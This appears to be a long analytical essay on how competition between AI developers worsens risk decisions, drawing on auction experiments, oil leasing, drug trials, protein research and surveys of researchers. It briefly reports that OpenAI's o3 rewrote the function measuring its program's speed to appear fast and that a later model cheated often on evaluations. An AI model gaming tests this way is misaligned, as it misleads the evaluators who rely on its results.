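One objection was that participants could lose no more than the cash they started with, so reckless bidding might have been rational. Other experimenters tested this by making participants work off their losses at jobs such as photocopying, and found much the same overbidding. An AI developer does have limited liability, since it cannot lose more than the company is worth. That gives it a reason to take risks, in addition to any risks it takes by misjudging what its rivals know.

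Experience helps, but it doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar settings. In the laboratory, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers avoided the curse at work by using rules of thumb that were useless in an unfamiliar setting. Harrison and List similarly found that experienced traders avoided the curse in familiar roles but often suffered from it in unfamiliar ones. In a related takeover game, 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result after each one, but only five learned to stop making offers that lost money on average.

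The most experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's survey rarely bid more than the item's expected value to a winner, though they still bid too aggressively. They saw the true value after every auction, whereas AI developers make few decisions about new kinds of model and seldom find out what would have happened if they had waited. Developers will therefore probably make only part of the correction, and so fall somewhere between firms that take other developers' silence into account and firms that ignore it.

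### Oil companies and the price of winning

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* recounts that the oil company Arco once won every drilling lease it bid for at a sale, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Three of its engineers, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, had the job of preventing a repeat, and in 1971 they argued that a company tends to win the leases it has overvalued. They wrote that the Gulf of Mexico had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union" since 1950.

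Later figures seemed to support them. Thaler cited a study of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969, which found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, with future income discounted at 12.5% a year. Only 22% of the leases made a profit.

A second study of the same sales used a discount rate of 5% after inflation and found that the companies had made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010), in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, reviewed the evidence up to 1982 and judged the bids consistent with rational competition. The record is disputed, and companies also had a motive to exaggerate the winner's curse, since a company that persuades its rivals to fear it may face lower bids at the next sale.

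Correcting for the curse can be difficult even for a company that understands it. The auction survey reports a geologist's account of a major oil company whose bidding department began to discount its geologists' estimates. The company then won very few auctions, so the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

Oil companies behaved very differently once they owned a lease. Nobody else could drill there for five years. Haile and colleagues reported that where neighbouring leases had different owners, companies delayed exploratory drilling for longer than was efficient. Drilling on one lease reveals a good deal about the next, so each owner had a reason to let its neighbour drill first. Companies can evidently wait to learn from others when no rival can take the prize in the meantime.

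### How drug companies respond to a rival's failure

Inferring bad news from silence is harder than responding to bad news that a rival has announced, which drug companies do well. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects in the second of the three main phases of human trials between 1997 and 2014. When a rival abandoned a drug that treated the same disease in the same way, a company became more than twice as likely to end its own project over the next two quarters.

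The companies dropped out even though they had just lost a competitor. The chance of ending a project rose by only 17% if the failed drug worked in the same way but treated a different disease, and didn't detectably change on average if it treated the same disease in a different way. The companies were probably reacting to the news, rather than just seeing their own similar drugs fail at about the same time, because exits were no more common than usual in the three quarters before the announcements.

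In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that a new type of cancer drug had failed in a trial. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three of its own trials.

Such reactions are possible because drug companies can follow one another's progress. They register trials publicly and usually announce when they abandon a drug, often in press releases or reports to investors. The details can take years to appear, or never appear. Academic researchers are more secretive about failure. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a finding that studies with null results are 40% less likely to be published than those with statistically significant results.

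### What AI developers tell one another

AI developers fall somewhere between drug companies and academic scientists. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and then explained publicly how its tests had missed the problem. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models.

The joint tests covered only models already on the market, and the GPT-4o report also came after a release. Such reports can help a rival with its next model, but they provide little information about models that a developer decided to hold back. OpenAI's early warning about Astra's cybersecurity capability was more useful in this respect because it came while the company was still deciding what to do.

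Other developers have been slower to share safety information. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to judge how well its rivals protect their models, so it can hardly tell whether a rival's silence means a test has gone badly.

Firms have a commercial reason for this secrecy. Bobtcheff and colleagues considered two firms, one of which discloses more of its failures than the other. The more secretive firm learns from both firms' observations, while its rival learns mainly from its own. In the example, if one firm publishes every failure and the other publishes none, the secretive firm has an expected profit of 0.075 and the open firm has an expected profit of zero.

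Safety tests can also show rivals how advanced an AI system is, which may lead them to take fewer safety precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A developer can reduce this problem by sharing the test, or a description of what went wrong, without the system's full results.

### Whether to share the prize or the news first

Bobtcheff and colleagues argue that regulators can be wrong to make developers disclose their failures if the winner takes everything. When firms take their rivals' silence into account, a bad project goes ahead 25% of the time with or without disclosure, but disclosure makes it happen sooner: with five firms, the typical date moves from 1.83 years to 0.28. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent bad investments would prefer the delay. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend reducing winner-take-all competition before requiring disclosure.

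Softening the competition makes firms more careful because losing the race then costs them less. Suppose that, whenever the project turns out to be good, the firm that comes second receives a payment of L. With two firms, each then invests only when its confidence reaches

I / (1 − L)

If L is one sixth, this is 96%, the level society wanted in the earlier example. The chance that a bad project goes ahead falls from 25% to 4.2%. Tan's proposal for sharing the profits of AI works similarly, though in that model neither player learns anything while waiting.

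Requiring every firm to be equally open can also remove a useful imbalance. When only one of the two firms publishes its failures, the secretive firm has little to fear from its less informed rival and can wait for more evidence. A bad project then goes ahead only about 6% of the time. But neither firm would volunteer to be the open one without a reward, and a regulator could hardly exempt one AI developer from a safety rule that applied to the others.

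The case against requiring disclosure first depends on firms fully correcting for silence, and the experiments suggest that most people don't. If five firms ignore silence, publishing failures cuts the chance of a bad investment from 76.3% to 25%. Kagel and Levin found a similar effect when they announced the lowest private estimate to all bidders. In theory, the announcement should have raised the seller's income by $1.78 per auction, but in large groups it lowered income by $1.79. They concluded that it had corrected the most optimistic bidders. The most optimistic actors also cause the unilateralist's curse.

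Armstrong thought that large technology companies had a particular duty to distrust their first judgment of an innovation. They can release it to many people at once, and governments may be unable to withdraw it if it proves popular. Telling such a company about a rival's failed test is more reliable than expecting it to guess from the rival's silence. In the model, disclosure would make firms invest sooner, but only because racing is their only response to good news. A regulator could require developers to report failed safety tests and set a minimum testing period, so that they could not use what they learned from one another to launch sooner.

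## Whether haste makes risk estimates worse

A developer that expects a rival to launch soon has less time to test its own model. Less testing makes its estimate of the risk less reliable, even if it doesn't bias the estimate. According to the formula for the combined effect, this loss of reliability alone is enough to cause more harmful steps.

If a developer bases its estimate on n equally good and independent tests, the spread of its errors, s, is proportional to 1/√n. Running 36% fewer tests therefore raises s from 1 to 1.25. A developer with a threshold of zero then takes the clearly bad step (V* = −2.5) if it overestimates the step's value by more than 2 standard deviations, instead of 2.5 with the full set of tests.

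| Share of the evidence gathered | Spread of errors (s) | One developer goes ahead | At least one of ten goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| 64% | 1.25 | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 3.9% | 32.5% |
| 25% | 2.00 | 10.6% | 67.3% |

Larger errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but a developer that is too pessimistic about a bad step will rightly decide not to take it.

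If the danger is rare, short tests usually miss it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs. A tester who does 300 runs has a 5% chance of seeing no misbehavior, while one who does 50 has a 61% chance. Most testers who do 50 runs would therefore report a clean model, though the average rate they measure would still be close to 1%, because the others would overestimate it.

Haste does the most damage when a developer plans to launch a model unless it finds a problem. It does less damage if the developer treats the model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, because a short test will not convince the developer that the model is safe.

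### Rivals in the laboratory

*Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks* (Phillips, 2014) describes an experiment with 180 students in Basel, which was also published as "Rivals in the dark". The students chose between two virtual urns of numbered balls and earned money according to the average number in the urn they ended up with. Before choosing, they could draw as many balls as they liked for free. Thirty-six students played alone and 144 played in pairs. In a pair, whoever stopped drawing first took the urn they preferred, and the other player got the other urn.

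Students playing alone drew a median of 18 balls and chose the better urn 71% of the time. In pairs, the median was one draw, and the player who chose first picked the better urn 58% of the time. Part of the drop in draws was automatic, because the faster player ended the search for both. But this effect would have reduced the median only to 11 if the students had searched as they did alone.

Such haste can make sense for the individual. In Phillips's simulations, someone whose rival planned to draw eight balls did best by stopping after seven, which gave an 83% chance of getting the better urn. Stopping after five gave an 80% chance, and stopping after nine gave 16%. Against a rival who was equally likely to stop anywhere between one and 50, the best plan was to stop after six. The best number of draws tended to fall as more players competed for the same number of urns. More rivals may therefore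 increase both the size of each developer's errors and the number of developers who could make them.

Competing students were also more likely to stop searching after a good first draw. Half of those who first drew a positive number chose immediately, compared with 21% of those who first drew a negative one. A developer that stops testing after a reassuring first result would make the same kind of mistake.

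An important limit of the game as a model of AI development is that one player's mistake gave the other player the better urn, so nobody had to worry about harming everyone. People might search for longer if they had that worry.

Competition could make people work faster instead of gathering less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, tested this with 260 students in Arizona. A journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The students could uncover as many of 25 hidden tiles as they wanted before guessing whether most were yellow or blue. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents. In the competitive version, a student gained or lost nothing if a rival had already guessed correctly.

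Competing students uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles on average, and their guesses were correct seven percentage points less often. Half of all the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could have gathered evidence faster by working harder. Competition did not detectably make them work harder, although the result was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Within this half, competing students uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles, and their guesses were again correct seven percentage points less often.

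These games were short and had small stakes. A computer model suggests that the habit could also spread through a profession. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan found, in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, that rewarding whoever published first led simulated scientists to use smaller and smaller samples. The harm was smaller if new studies cost more to start or if coming second was better rewarded. Starting a frontier model is very expensive, which may offer some protection.

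### Rushed proteins

The best evidence from real work comes from biologists who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records how precise the experimental data are and how well each proposed structure fits them. Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* to study how competition affects quality.

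They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to the more promising structures. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of haste, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams meant to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell for more promising proteins, but less steeply. The difference between the two groups implies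 that competition made scientists finish the promising structures over four months faster and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that promising proteins are harder to the same degree for both groups.

A second comparison used human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses but are no more complex than other proteins. The extra competition was associated with work that was two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This method is less convincing because scientists may treat human proteins differently for reasons other than competition.

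Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey of 309 structural biologists, who estimated how long they would take to finish an imagined project. They expected to take 17 months if told they almost certainly had no rival, and 11 if told they almost certainly had one. If evidence accumulates steadily, the shorter time would increase the spread of errors by 24%, close to the increase from 1 to 1.25 in the table. The effect may be smaller, because a score for the checks they planned to make was only 3.4% lower in the group with a rival. However, scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

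Some of this haste may be based on a mistake. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, that scientists think the consequences of losing such a race "are catastrophic when they're probably not".

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimated that this repeat work had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also replace a flawed model, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded or undo harm done with them.

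### How long AI developers test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds, from the same report, that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one of them called the change "reckless". When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred the newsletter to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

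If evidence fell in proportion to testing time, cutting testing from 26 weeks to one would make the spread of errors about five times as large. A lone developer would then take the clearly bad step 31% of the time. The real effect must be much smaller, because testers can run the most revealing tests first and automate many of them. The reported figures also compare the longest testing period with some of the shortest.

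METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, according to The Decoder. METR found that the model cheated in about 1–2% of test cases. In one, it rewrote the function that measured its program's speed so that the program appeared very fast. A three-week test can therefore reveal a fairly rare fault, but a tester with time for only a few dozen runs could easily have missed it.

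METR wrote that it had done its testing "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would bring out better performance. Testers who run out of time to discover what a model can do will tend to underestimate its abilities, even if they have no wish to find it safe.

Developers have since offered outside testers more access, though on their own terms. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, which could add weeks of evidence without delaying a launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also expanding such work, but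 that doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence.

That same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test their new models. Anthropic, at least, later relented. In December, the institute described its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

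The reports from 2025 support the claim that a leading developer spent less time gathering evidence while competing with others, as we would expect from the experiments. None of this shows how much worse the companies' risk estimates became.

### When more time would not help

Automation could make up for some of the lost time. A developer would need to collect evidence 26 times as fast to gather six months' worth in a week, and computers can run thousands of copies of a test at once. But some problems take time to appear. annawang (2026) noted in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that short tests are less likely to reveal faults that involve memory, long tasks or many AI agents working together.

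Testers can also gather some evidence before a model exists. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated how capable the company's models might become, at most, over the following six months. Such a forecast depends less on the time available before each launch. METR added that a convincing assessment of some risks, such as sabotage inside the laboratory, might require much closer cooperation with the developer.

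More testing also cannot correct a flaw in the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. The estimate of its abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. Repeating the tests would have shown more precisely how often the model cheated, but would not have settled how to count the tasks on which it did.

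The model can allow for this by dividing the variance of a developer's errors (s²) into two parts:

s² = f² + r²/n

Here f is the typical error from flaws in the tests, and r²/n is the part of the squared error that shrinks as a developer runs more tests. Suppose f² is 0.64 and r²/n is 0.36, so s is 1. Halving the number of tests raises s only to 1.17, and a lone developer then takes the clearly bad step 1.6% of the time, rather than the 3.9% in the table. Haste therefore matters less when more of the error comes from flaws in the tests.

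But if developers use the same tests, they share the tests' flaws, while each makes its own errors from doing too few tests. Haste then lowers the correlation between their errors, in this example from 0.64 to 0.47. With five developers, the chance that at least one takes the clearly bad step rises from 2.3% to 6.3%, and the effective number of actors rises slightly, from 3.7 to 4.0.

Competition can improve the evidence. Felgenhauer's *Competition for publication-based rewards* models researchers who can run honest experiments or manipulate their results. More competition reduces what each researcher can expect to gain, which may make manipulation no longer worthwhile. The argument applies less well to AI developers, because the prize they are competing for is growing so fast.

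Rivals also have a reason to look for faults in one another's products, much as later teams improved on rushed protein structures. This scrutiny helps most with faults that appear before they do serious damage, but it usually comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

A minimum testing period would give developers time to find such faults before using a model. annawang proposed that developers file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a sufficiently advanced model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, and developers could keep training the model in the meantime. For the extra days to produce better estimates, the rule would also have to specify what developers test.

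## Whether competition rewards optimism about risk

Haste makes estimates of risk less accurate, but competition could also bias them toward optimism. People who think a danger is small may be more likely to enter a race and stay in it (selection), or more likely to win it (reward). People who are racing may also persuade themselves that the danger is small (motivated belief). Each would increase b, the optimism bias in the formula.

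### Who enters and who stays

Selection can make a developer's staff too optimistic about AI even if the population they come from is unbiased. Suppose that building frontier AI is mildly bad (V* = −1), that people's estimates of its value have independent standard normal errors, and that people join a developer only if their estimate is above zero. About 16% of people would join, and on average they would overestimate the value by 1.5.

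This is the curse at an earlier stage, and it affects later decisions if people who are too optimistic about building AI are also too optimistic about particular models. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, someone who joined would approve the clearly bad step (V* = −2.5) 2.7% of the time, versus 0.6% for someone picked at random. Even a developer with no rivals would attract optimists, but competition strengthens this selection if developers that hesitate fall behind, because the people running the leading companies are then those who hesitated least.

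Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether people overrate themselves when they decide to compete. In each round, students chose whether to enter a market with room for between two and eight of them. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants as a group broke even if there were five more than the market had room for. The ranking was random in some rounds and based on the students' test scores in others.

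More students entered when skill decided the ranking. The difference was largest in groups that had volunteered knowing that their skill would affect their earnings, and these groups lost money on average in the skill rounds. Their members seem to have overlooked that the others had volunteered for the same reason. The students predicted the number of entrants fairly well, so many of them apparently expected the average entrant to lose money but thought they would do better themselves.

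Entrepreneurs show a similar pattern. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 of them for *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). Of these, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave a business like theirs a chance that high.

However, people don't overrate themselves at everything. *Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Moore and Cain, 2007) found that too many people entered contests at easy tasks and too few entered contests at difficult ones. Making advanced AI safe is presumably difficult, so developers may not overrate their ability to do it. These studies also measured people's confidence that they would win, not their confidence that a technology won't harm everyone.

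Selection for optimism about risk continues after a developer enters the field if its worried employees leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic over safety. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Other researchers, particularly at Google, had also resigned over safety.

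A few resignations change the average opinion very little. If the most worried 10% of a company's staff left, the average estimate among the rest would become more favourable by about 0.2 standard deviations. The most worried 30% would have to leave to shift it by 0.5, the bias used in the earlier examples. A departure matters more if the person had the authority to stop a release.

People who worry about AI risk also join AI developers. In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

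### When overconfidence wins a contest

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, showed when a contest favours people who overrate their own strength. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without loss. If both do, each loses c and the stronger one gets the resource. An individual claims the resource if it believes it is stronger than its rival, but it can only estimate the rival's strength.

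Overconfidence leads individuals into some fights they lose, but it also wins them resources that a stronger, more cautious rival leaves unclaimed, and stops them from walking away from fights they would have won. When errors about the rival are normally distributed, overconfidence spreads through the population if r/c is above about 0.7, and underconfidence spreads if r/c is below that. The threshold is the same with three contestants. In a simpler version where every error is the same size, overconfidence takes over completely only if r/c is above 1.5.

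Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and competing head to head creates a 10% chance of a disaster that means a loss of 1,000 for each of them. The expected cost is 100, so the ratio of prize to expected cost (r/c) is 1, and overconfidence is an advantage. If the chance of disaster is 20%, r/c is 0.5 and underconfidence is an advantage. The advantage switches from overconfidence to underconfidence when the chance of disaster is about 14%.

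Competition can weed out overconfident developers only if their overconfidence hurts them. A developer whose methods carry a 2% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time, investors and recruits see its lead but not the risk it took, and rivals may copy its methods. AI competition could therefore reward overconfidence even when the full expected harm outweighs the benefits.

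Johnson and Fowler also found that the favoured bias, whether overconfidence or underconfidence, grows as individuals become less certain about their rivals. They expected overconfidence to be especially common with new or complex technologies, provided that the prize is large enough compared with the losses from competing for it. The model is about how individuals judge their own strength, though, so it supports the premise about optimism only if developers who overrate their abilities also overrate their safeguards.

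### How denial spreads

Selection and reward favour people who already hold certain beliefs, but having a stake in a project can also change what people believe about it, as Bénabou (2013) explained in *Groupthink*. In his model, every member of a group sees the same warning about a shared project. Members who accept the warning can stop contributing, but they lose the pleasure of looking forward to success. Ignoring it lets them keep that pleasure, though they may go on working on something harmful.

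How the others respond affects this choice. If they ignore the warning and continue with a harmful project, their denial makes the future worse and the truth harder to accept. Each member then has more reason to deny it too, which Bénabou called "Mutually Assured Delusion". The opposite happens if the others' optimism does good, for example when a team keeps working hard on a project that is less promising than it hoped but still worthwhile. The truth is then easier to accept, so denial by some members makes the others less likely to deny it.

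Let q be the probability that there is no warning. The project is worth θH without a warning and θL, a negative amount, with one. The share of each member's payoff that depends on what others do is 1 − α. The same group can settle into either realism or collective denial, depending on what its members expect of one another, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and if the members value hope enough to be tempted by denial, but not so much that they would always choose it. If q is 90%, θH is 10 and θL is −5, the condition holds when more than 30% of each member's payoff depends on the others.

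Bénabou wrote mainly about single organisations and financial markets, but he suggested that his reasoning could apply to problems such as global warming. It could also apply to an AI race, in which everyone's safety depends on what every developer does. If it does, people at a careful company would find the truth harder to face when their competitors were reckless, and one developer's optimism could spread to the others even if they all saw the same evidence.

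A greater danger makes people's own mistakes more harmful to them, which encourages realism, but it also makes other people's denial more frightening. In a group whose members depend heavily on one another, worse news can therefore turn realism into denial. Bénabou thought collective denial was most likely with new and complex technologies that usually turn out well but have a small chance of disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. He also found that subordinates tend to adopt their leaders' beliefs, because leaders' decisions affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect leaders.

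Some of the best evidence that stakes change beliefs comes from an experiment by Mayraz, which Bénabou cited. Mayraz assigned participants to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. Because Mayraz assigned the roles, optimists could not have chosen the one that suited them.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. At the peak of the American housing bubble before the 2008 crisis, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of companies outside housing to buy a house. They risked their own money, so they probably believed in the market. But people who already believed in rising house prices may have been drawn to that career.

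### What insiders and outsiders expect

If competition makes AI developers optimistic about risk, their staff should think AI less dangerous than equally well-informed outsiders do. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers, most of them at universities. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

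This could reflect bias, but people in companies may also know something that others don't. The survey item was about the public's level of worry, so a researcher could agree with it and still think the risk was high. Researchers in companies and universities were about equally likely to say that most people do not understand the potential risks. Only about 5% of those invited finished the survey, and most of today's frontier models did not exist when they answered it.

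Researchers as a whole were more positive than the public: 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% in a separate survey of people in the UK. But other comparisons show that people who know more about AI can expect both more benefit and more harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%.

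The institute's experts include academics, policy specialists and people in industry, so these figures do not isolate the views of developers' staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is evidence against a large industry bias, although few of the industry professionals may work on the decisions that matter most.

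Selection also affects who answers such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half the researchers in another survey gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who expect doom. If others refused for the same reason, the survey overstated the field's concern.

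### Leaders who see the danger and carry on

Several leaders of AI companies publicly give high probabilities of catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition selects people who think AI is safe. Axios reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

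The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were no more pessimistic than these company insiders. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. The definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the insiders do not seem unusually complacent.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That admission seems unlikely to reassure investors, which counts against the view of some people that his warning was marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

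Amodei's response to Coxon's resignation is an even clearer example. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan to keep building. Paddo concluded from this agreement that their disagreement "was never about the facts". Amodei thought that an extra year or two for alignment work before models reached critical capabilities "could greatly reduce the risk", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

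They could still disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. A leader who thinks the risk is 25% if the company continues and 27% if it pauses has a reason to continue. If a pause would in fact lower the risk to 24%, continuing is a mistake, even though the leader was right about the risk of continuing.

Fear of a great danger may even encourage this kind of mistake, because the more someone fears what rivals will build, the more valuable it will seem to have a careful developer at the frontier. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable).

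### "Better us than them"

Coxon's account suggests that beliefs about rivals influence people inside the companies. As Stanciuc summarised it, researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

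This is one person's impression after four months at the company, but it fits the distrust that led people to found several laboratories. It also resembles the attitude of the students who expected the average entrant to lose money but entered anyway. Leaders who consider the AI race dangerous may likewise make an exception for their own company.

Like Tan's two players, the developers cannot all be right that they are safer than their rivals. But the most careful developer would be right, and its founders may have entered the race because they correctly judged that others were careless.

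Motivated belief could also play a part, since people are more comfortable thinking that their work makes a dangerous race safer than that it makes the race worse. To test whether developers overrate their own relative safety, researchers could ask each developer's staff to rate their own company's safeguards and their rivals', then compare the answers with independent ratings. None of the surveys above did this. The evidence that competition causes such overrating therefore comes mostly from studies of people other than AI developers, along with a few statements from insiders.

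### How bias and the curse combine

Bostrom and colleagues distinguished bias from the curse because a bias would be dangerous even in a lone developer. But when any of several developers can act alone, the most biased one has the greatest influence on the outcome. The table shows the chance that at least one of five developers with thresholds of zero takes the clearly bad step, both when a given total bias is split equally among them and when one developer has all of it.

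| Average bias of the five developers | All five equally biased | One developer has all the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 8.6% | 32.6% |

In the middle row, one developer overestimates the step's value by 1 on average, and the other four are unbiased. In about three-quarters of the cases where someone takes the step, the biased developer is among those who take it.

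An industry-wide average can therefore hide most of the danger. *Introducing LEAP* may be right that people in industry are no more optimistic than other experts, but one unusually optimistic company would be enough to cause trouble. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. If the heads of frontier developers differed even a fraction as much, the least worried of them would matter far more than the average.

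Competition can make the unilateralist's curse worse without making the typical developer more optimistic. It may bring in a company that is unusually biased toward optimism, or reward an existing one for its boldness. If denial spreads as Bénabou described, the other developers may also become less likely to object.

### When a rewarded belief is still honest

Even a sincere mistake about risk counts as honest here only if the developer's potential gains did not cause it. For example, a founder might have underestimated the danger of AI long before there was money in it. If competition later puts that founder in charge of a leading company, the error is still honest, although competition explains why it now matters.

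A manager who comes to think a model is safe because the company needs to release it may be just as sincere. But the manager would have judged the model differently with nothing at stake, so the error is not honest in this sense. A board might also appoint an optimistic chief executive because optimism attracts investors. The chief executive's belief would be honest, but the company would have chosen it for gain, so the incentive explanation fits the company better.

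The distinction affects which remedies will work. New evidence can correct an honest optimist, as the theory of the curse assumes, but someone with a motive to believe the risk is low may discount it. In experiments by Eil and Rao, which Bénabou cited, people revised their opinions of their own intelligence and looks about as much as they should after good news, but too little after bad news. Some even paid to avoid learning their exact scores.

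Bénabou argued that organisations should protect dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives everyone may prefer to silence whoever brings it. An AI developer could do this by protecting whistleblowers and by giving the final decision on a release to people who don't profit from it. It could also let employees who resign over safety keep some of the equity they were due to receive, so worried staff would lose less by speaking up.

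## How to tell honest error from incentives

When a developer takes a dangerous step, outsiders cannot tell from the act alone why it did so. The developer may simply disagree with its critics about the risk. It may see the risk and accept it to protect its position, or it may believe the step is safe because the potential gain has biased its judgment.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, and Carl Shulman argued about this on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. They were commenting on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), which suggested that everyone might privately think the race was madness while nobody wanted to be the one urging caution.

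### The case for ordinary disagreement

Barnett started from a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society keeps developing AI until the extra growth no longer justifies the extra risk of extinction. In this model, the people who gain from AI also bear its risks, so nobody profits at someone else's expense.

Barnett thought the real situation was similar. A factory can send its waste downstream, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill its makers too. Higher incomes and new medicines would reach most people whichever company finished first. Founders and employees also own billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would wipe out. He concluded that the reason for the apparent race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that developers move at different speeds because they estimate the risks and benefits differently.

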